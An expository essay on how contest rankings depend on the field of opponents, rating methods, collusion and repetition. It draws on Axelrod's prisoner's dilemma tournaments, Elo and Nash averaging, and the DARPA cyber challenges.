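A contestant's rank depends on which other entrants it faces. A well-known series of computer tournaments in the iterated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. In this game, two programs meet for many moves, and on each move they choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more than cooperating on any single move, but over a long match, two programs that keep cooperating score three times as much as two that keep defecting.

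The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two tournaments in which every entry played every other. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the second tournament's 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. The winner varied, even with the same entrants and rules, because some entries choose moves at random. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

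Changing the set of opponents made a bigger difference. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies, the highest-ranked original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Tit for tat had done well partly because its original opponents suited it. Entrants to the second tournament knew it had won the first, so many submitted programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The entries cooperated on 75% of all moves.

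The ranking also depended on the rules. When 1% of moves were switched to the opposite of what a program had chosen, Borufsen's entry came tenth of the original 63, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the entrants would probably have prepared for such errors if the rules had mentioned them.

### Elo ratings and copies

For games between two players, organisers often use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, explain how they work and where they fail. The difference between two ratings gives a player's expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

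expected result of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^d), where d = (B's rating − A's rating) / 400

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% on average, and one rated 400 points above, 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K is usually 16 or 32. If it is 32 and the players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

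Because each entrant has a single rating, the formula implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. But an attack-defense contest could work like rock, paper, scissors, with A always beating B, B always beating C, and C always beating A. This could happen if A's attacks got past B's kind of repair, B's attacks got past C's, and C's attacks got past A's. Each entrant would win half its games, so all three would have the same rating, and the formula would give every game even odds even though every result was certain.

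Now someone enters an exact copy of B, and games between the two copies count as draws.

| Entrant | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy of B | – | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Nobody's ability has changed, but A has gained an opponent it always beats, and C has gained one it always loses to. Elo ratings fitted to these results put A about 183 points above C, which implies that A should win 74% of their games, even though A loses all of them.

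Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder case among programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of their games. The second version always beat a program called Zen, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of their games. Based on their Elo ratings, the predicted favourite was wrong in two of the three pairings.

Copies of an agent can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B among the entrants, the Elo ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time. Near-copies are likely in contests between AI agents because many entrants may run on the same language model, as all of them did in Security Arena's open competition.

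### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a method whose ratings don't change when copies of an entrant are added. Imagine two managers who each choose an entrant to play against the other's. If C beats A, a manager who always chooses A will lose to one who chooses C, so it is safer to choose at random with the right probabilities. Nash averaging finds probabilities that no opposing manager can beat on average, which form a Nash equilibrium. It then rates each entrant by its expected result against an opponent drawn with those probabilities. If several sets of probabilities qualify, it uses the most even one.

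In the cycle of three, the odds of meeting each entrant are one third, and everyone breaks even. When the copy of B is added, the two versions split B's third, so the odds of meeting each are one sixth. Every entrant is still as likely to meet an opponent it beats as one it loses to, so all the ratings stay equal.

The method assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. It also needs a varied field, because the weight each opponent receives depends only on the entrants included. The evaluator can't control how much each opponent or task counts, and the method can discard a lot of data. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight programs that had played 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents. The method gave weight to only four games and ranked four programs joint first. When they added human scores and a program that acted at random, it again gave weight to only four games,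 three of which had received none before.

The ratings can also change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three entrants' ratings all stay at 0 while one entrant gradually gains an advantage, until another's rating suddenly drops to −1.5.

Lanctot and colleagues recommend a method from voting theory called maximal lotteries. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the entrants. For every pair of entrants, the organiser counts the tasks that favour one and subtracts those that favour the other. The method then assigns each entrant a probability, so that an entrant drawn at random with these probabilities would, on average, at least tie the vote against any rival. An entrant that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks gets a probability of 1. To produce a full ranking, the organiser removes the winner or winners and repeats the process.

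Maximal lotteries take every task into account without requiring anyone to decide how points in one game compare with points in another. Adding copies of an entrant makes no difference, but adding copies of a task does, because Lanctot and colleagues want evaluators to be able to give some tasks more weight. The method assumes that a ranking within each task is enough, so it discards the size of each win. If one system scored slightly more than a rival on 42 of the Cyber Grand Challenge's 82 services and far less on the other 40, it would still win the vote between them 42 to 40.

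Neither method can remove an entrant's effect on play. An eighth system in the 2016 final might have broken services that no other system broke, and reweighting the scores afterwards would not have shown what the systems it attacked would have scored without it.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a method whose ratings are unaffected by copies of an entrant. It works in games with any number of players, including games with mixed motives. The method draws a line-up of one entrant for each player, rather than a single opponent. The odds of each line-up are chosen so that no player could expect to gain by ignoring the draw and always using the same entrant. An entrant's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always using that entrant, so the highest possible rating is zero.

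This requires the result of every possible line-up. With seven places and seven systems, any of which can fill several places, there are 1,716 line-ups. Playing each one once, at just over nine hours per contest as in 2016, would take about 1.8 years.

### Entrants that help each other

A team can also deliberately enter helpers in the contest, such as the sham teams that the Cyber Grand Challenge organisers feared in their open online qualifier. Price and colleagues call these teams "sock puppets". If the security score had depended mainly on entrants' attacks, a team whose sham teams submitted only attacks it could block would have looked better defended than its rivals without being more secure.

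The organisers also used reference attacks, so a team earned nothing by blocking only sham attacks. Sham teams could still hurt a rival, but only to a limited extent. A system with a perfect repair and a working proof of vulnerability scored 4 for a program, and a sham team that broke the repair would have reduced that score to 3. To break the repair, the sham team had to find a real weakness that crashed the repaired program.

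The final had no reference attacks, but all seven teams had to qualify for it. Two of them could still have secretly agreed that one would put a back door in all its replacements and give the other the key before play began. The partner could have tried the key on all six rivals in every round, because failed attacks carried no penalty. Each success would have been worth up to 33 scoreboard points.

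The 82 services ran for a combined 1,422 rounds. Even excluding each service's first three rounds, before a replacement could go live, the back doors could have earned the partner about 39,000 points, more than the 33,794 that separated first place from last. Price and colleagues do not mention any such agreement between teams.

In 2004, a team did win a tournament this way. For a rerun of Axelrod's contest, the organisers explicitly invited researchers to submit more than one program. A group from the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28, or 112 of the 223 programs. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, describe how their programs worked:

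- Each program began a match with a prearranged sequence of moves that served as a password.
- If an ordinary member recognised its team leader, it cooperated while the leader defected, so the leader scored 5 points per move and the member scored 0.
- If an ordinary member did not recognise its opponent, it defected for the rest of the match, so the opponent could score little.

In one league, random errors changed some moves, which could have garbled the password. The group therefore used error-correcting codes, which add extra information so that a message can still be read despite some errors.

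Southampton's programs took the top three places in the league without errors. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, reports 117,057 points for the winner and 100,611 for the best program from outside Southampton, a lead of about 16%. Rogers and colleagues report a lead of 13%, apparently for the league with errors.

The winning leader played tit for tat against programs outside its team, so its advantage came mainly from its helpers. In simulations with random errors, Rogers and colleagues pitted a leader and four helpers against 18 other programs. The leader averaged 2.57 points per move, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same field.

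The University of Southampton (2004) openly described the winning programs as able to "collude", and the rules allowed collusion. The result shows that programs can recognise each other through their moves alone, but not how well the winner would have done without the 111 other programs from the same group.

Slany and Kienreich had a similar plan. They submitted a program with more than 10,000 named clones, but the organisers admitted only one. In a 200-move match, a clone would have given its leader 1,000 points but a stranger about 200. By their estimate, 100 more clones would have put their leader 43% ahead of Southampton's best program. They also submitted programs in the name of a fictional person, Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently didn't notice.

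For the 2005 tournament, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Many more researchers entered teams, and Southampton still won the league with errors, this time by 5%. Such a limit is also easy to evade if people can enter under other names. Slany, who taught 750 computer science students a year, points out that he could in theory have persuaded them all to enter.

Changing the format may not help either. Some researchers suggested holding a series of tournaments and removing the lowest scorer after each one, expecting the self-sacrificing helpers to go first. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations with errors, a team of five won 96% of ordinary tournaments. With elimination, it won 55% of the time when removal depended on scores in the latest tournament, but 100% when it depended on total scores so far. The helpers survived because they cooperated reliably with each other,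 while errors disrupted cooperation between other programs.

Organisers may also struggle to prove collusion. In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-ranked programs of helping the winner. They found that the same programs also helped their own entry, although they had made no arrangement with anyone. They also proved that no general procedure can always determine whether a set of programs is colluding, though organisers can still catch obvious cases.

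Restricting entry to a few trusted teams would reduce the risk but also exclude opponents the organisers would never have thought of. A better safeguard is to remove each submitter's programs in turn, recalculate the ranking, and see how far the leader falls. The organisers can do this from existing results if the tournament consists of separate two-player matches, but they would have to rerun an attack-defense contest because every entrant may have affected the others.

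### Many rounds, one event

The results of the 96 rounds in the 2016 final were not independent, because each service stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. An attack that worked in one round would probably work in the next, and a bad repair could keep losing points. Later rounds therefore repeated much of the information in earlier ones.

A standard formula for repeated measurements gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

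equivalent number of independent results = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number of rounds per service, and r is the correlation between results for the same service in different rounds. For each system, the final produced 1,422 results, one for each service in each round. If r was 0.8, these contained about as much information as 101 independent results. If r was 1, they contained no more information than 82 independent results, one for each service.

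Results for different services were not independent. In 2016, Mayhem had trouble receiving data, which affected its play on every service, and in 2025, a system that broke down lost all its remaining tasks. Organisers have to run the whole event more than once to find out how often a system breaks down.

Repeating a contest makes its ranking more reliable, but slowly. If the better of two systems finishes ahead in 60% of events, a single event ranks them wrongly 40% of the time. Picking the system that finishes ahead in most of five events is still wrong 32% of the time, and with 25 events it is wrong 15% of the time.

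The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together spent at least $355,500, so 25 finals would cost about $9 million in computing and language models alone. Shorter contests with new tasks would be cheaper to repeat, but they would be a weaker test of whether a system can run for six days.

Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers held three unscored exhibition rounds before the 2025 final, each with more tasks and larger budgets than the last. These rounds helped teams and organisers find faults that could have disrupted the final. Even if scored, they could not have served as repeated measurements, because the teams changed their systems between rounds.

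### Baselines, fixed opponents and records

Organisers can make a ranking more informative by entering simple programs of their own. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, an entrant that did nothing would have shown during the event that most systems were losing points by acting. It would also have shown how rivals treated such an entrant, which analysts can now only guess.

The organisers of the 2004 and 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournaments entered standard strategies alongside the submitted programs. In the 2005 league for single entries, one standard strategy chose its moves at random and another always did the opposite of its opponent's last move. Three submitted programs scored lower than both. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but without the standard entries, the ranking would not have shown that these programs did no better than random play.

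A baseline's rank can also reveal something unusual about the field. In the 2004 league without errors, the best-placed program from outside the Southampton group was grim trigger, a standard strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich attribute its success to the Southampton programs, which made up half the field and mostly defected against programs outside their group. More forgiving programs lost points because they kept trying to cooperate with the Southampton programs.

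Another option is to keep some opponents the same from one event to the next, so that a higher score can't result from weaker opposition. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) evaluated teams of learning agents against a fixed set of opponents, chosen from ten previously trained teams using Nash averaging.

A few well-chosen opponents can be surprisingly informative. Axelrod found that an entry's results against just five of the others predicted its overall score in the second tournament. In the form that Knight and colleagues give, with all scores as averages per move, his formula was

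overall score = 0.795 + 0.202a + 0.198b + 0.110c + 0.072d + 0.086e

where a to e are the entry's scores against the five. An entry that scored 3 against each of them would have a predicted overall score of 2.80. The formula explained about 98% of the variation in the original scores. When Knight and colleagues fitted it again to their repeated tournaments, it explained about 96%.

However, Axelrod chose the five after seeing the results, and the repeated tournaments used the same 63 entries. The same five might predict much less with a different set of entries. Builders who know the fixed opponents can also design a system specifically to beat them. Organisers can keep some of the opponents secret and replace a few each year, leaving enough unchanged to compare scores between years.

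Recorded attacks can serve the same purpose with fewer resources, but they can't adapt, and in Security Arena they rarely worked against defenders other than the original target. Preserving the entrants themselves, as Axelrod's second tournament did, is more useful. Only the published report survives from his first tournament, so nobody can test its entries against new opponents.

Preserved code also lets others check the original ranking. Champion, an entry named after its author, came second in the original tournament but twelfth in Knight and colleagues' reproduction. They found a counter in its code that did not always reset to zero, so information from one match could carry over to the next. They fixed the bug for their own runs but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

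Detailed results can also expose errors in how a contest was run. In 2004, grim trigger finished seven points ahead of Slany and Kienreich's best individual program. Abraham Heifets later noticed that grim trigger had played 0.92% more on average. Adjusting for this would have added more than 900 points to the score of Slany and Kienreich's program and put it ahead.

### Predicting performance elsewhere

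A ranking can be fair, repeatable and unaffected by copies, yet fail to predict how a system will perform outside the contest. Marris and colleagues say there are no general numerical measures for judging a rating method, so researchers usually prove that it has desirable mathematical properties instead. One such property, ignoring copies, makes a rating harder to distort but doesn't show that the rating predicts anything.

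Lanctot and colleagues tested how well ranking methods predict results in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them, so a player's success depends heavily on what the others do. From a set of 31,049 online games between people, they used each method to rank the players on 28,049 games, then compared the ranking with the results of the other 3,000. For each of these 3,000 games, they counted how many of the 21 pairs of players the method had put in the wrong order. They repeated the test with 50 random divisions of the data.

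Some voting methods made significantly fewer errors than Elo. The best was Copeland's method, which ranks players by their head-to-head record against each of the others. Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries overall, but they don't report testing that method here. It would have needed an entry for every pair of the 52,958 players, or about 2.8 billion entries, not the 2.8 million they state.

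This is evidence that a ranking can predict results, but only for the same people playing the same game. The games were also divided at random, so a method could use later games to "predict" earlier ones. Predicting later games from earlier ones alone would be a harder test. To show that Diplomacy rankings reflect a more general ability, researchers would need to compare them with the same players' results in something else, such as negotiations over real contracts.

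Researchers could start testing this for software by ranking the AI Cyber Challenge's systems separately on the planted flaws and the genuine ones, then checking whether the two rankings agree. But Zhang and colleagues count only 25 genuine flaws, and the systems that kept running longest had more chances to find both kinds.

The comparison also covered only seven systems, so their ranks would have to match closely, with a correlation of at least about 0.79, for the agreement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. All seven had already got through a semifinal, so they may have been too similar in ability for a strong relationship to show. A better study would include weaker systems, run all of them on software chosen by people who didn't know the ranking, and allow restarts after a crash.

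The DARPA contests provide no evidence on whether capture-the-flag results predict how well human players perform at work, because their entrants were programs. To test this, researchers could record the contest results of applicants for security jobs and hide those results from the managers who hire and assess them. A year later, they could compare the results with the managers' assessments and with records of the flaws each person had found or the intrusions they had handled. They would also need each person's experience and score on an ordinary skills test, to see whether contest results improve on predictions from those two measures alone.

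A survey of people who already have security jobs would be less convincing. Employers may have hired some of them because they did well in contests, and those hired despite poor results probably had other strengths, which could hide a real relationship between contest results and ability. People also choose whether to compete, so a positive correlation might reflect their interest in security more than the abilities the contest tests. In team events, one excellent player can raise the whole team's score, so it may not be clear whose ability the result measures.
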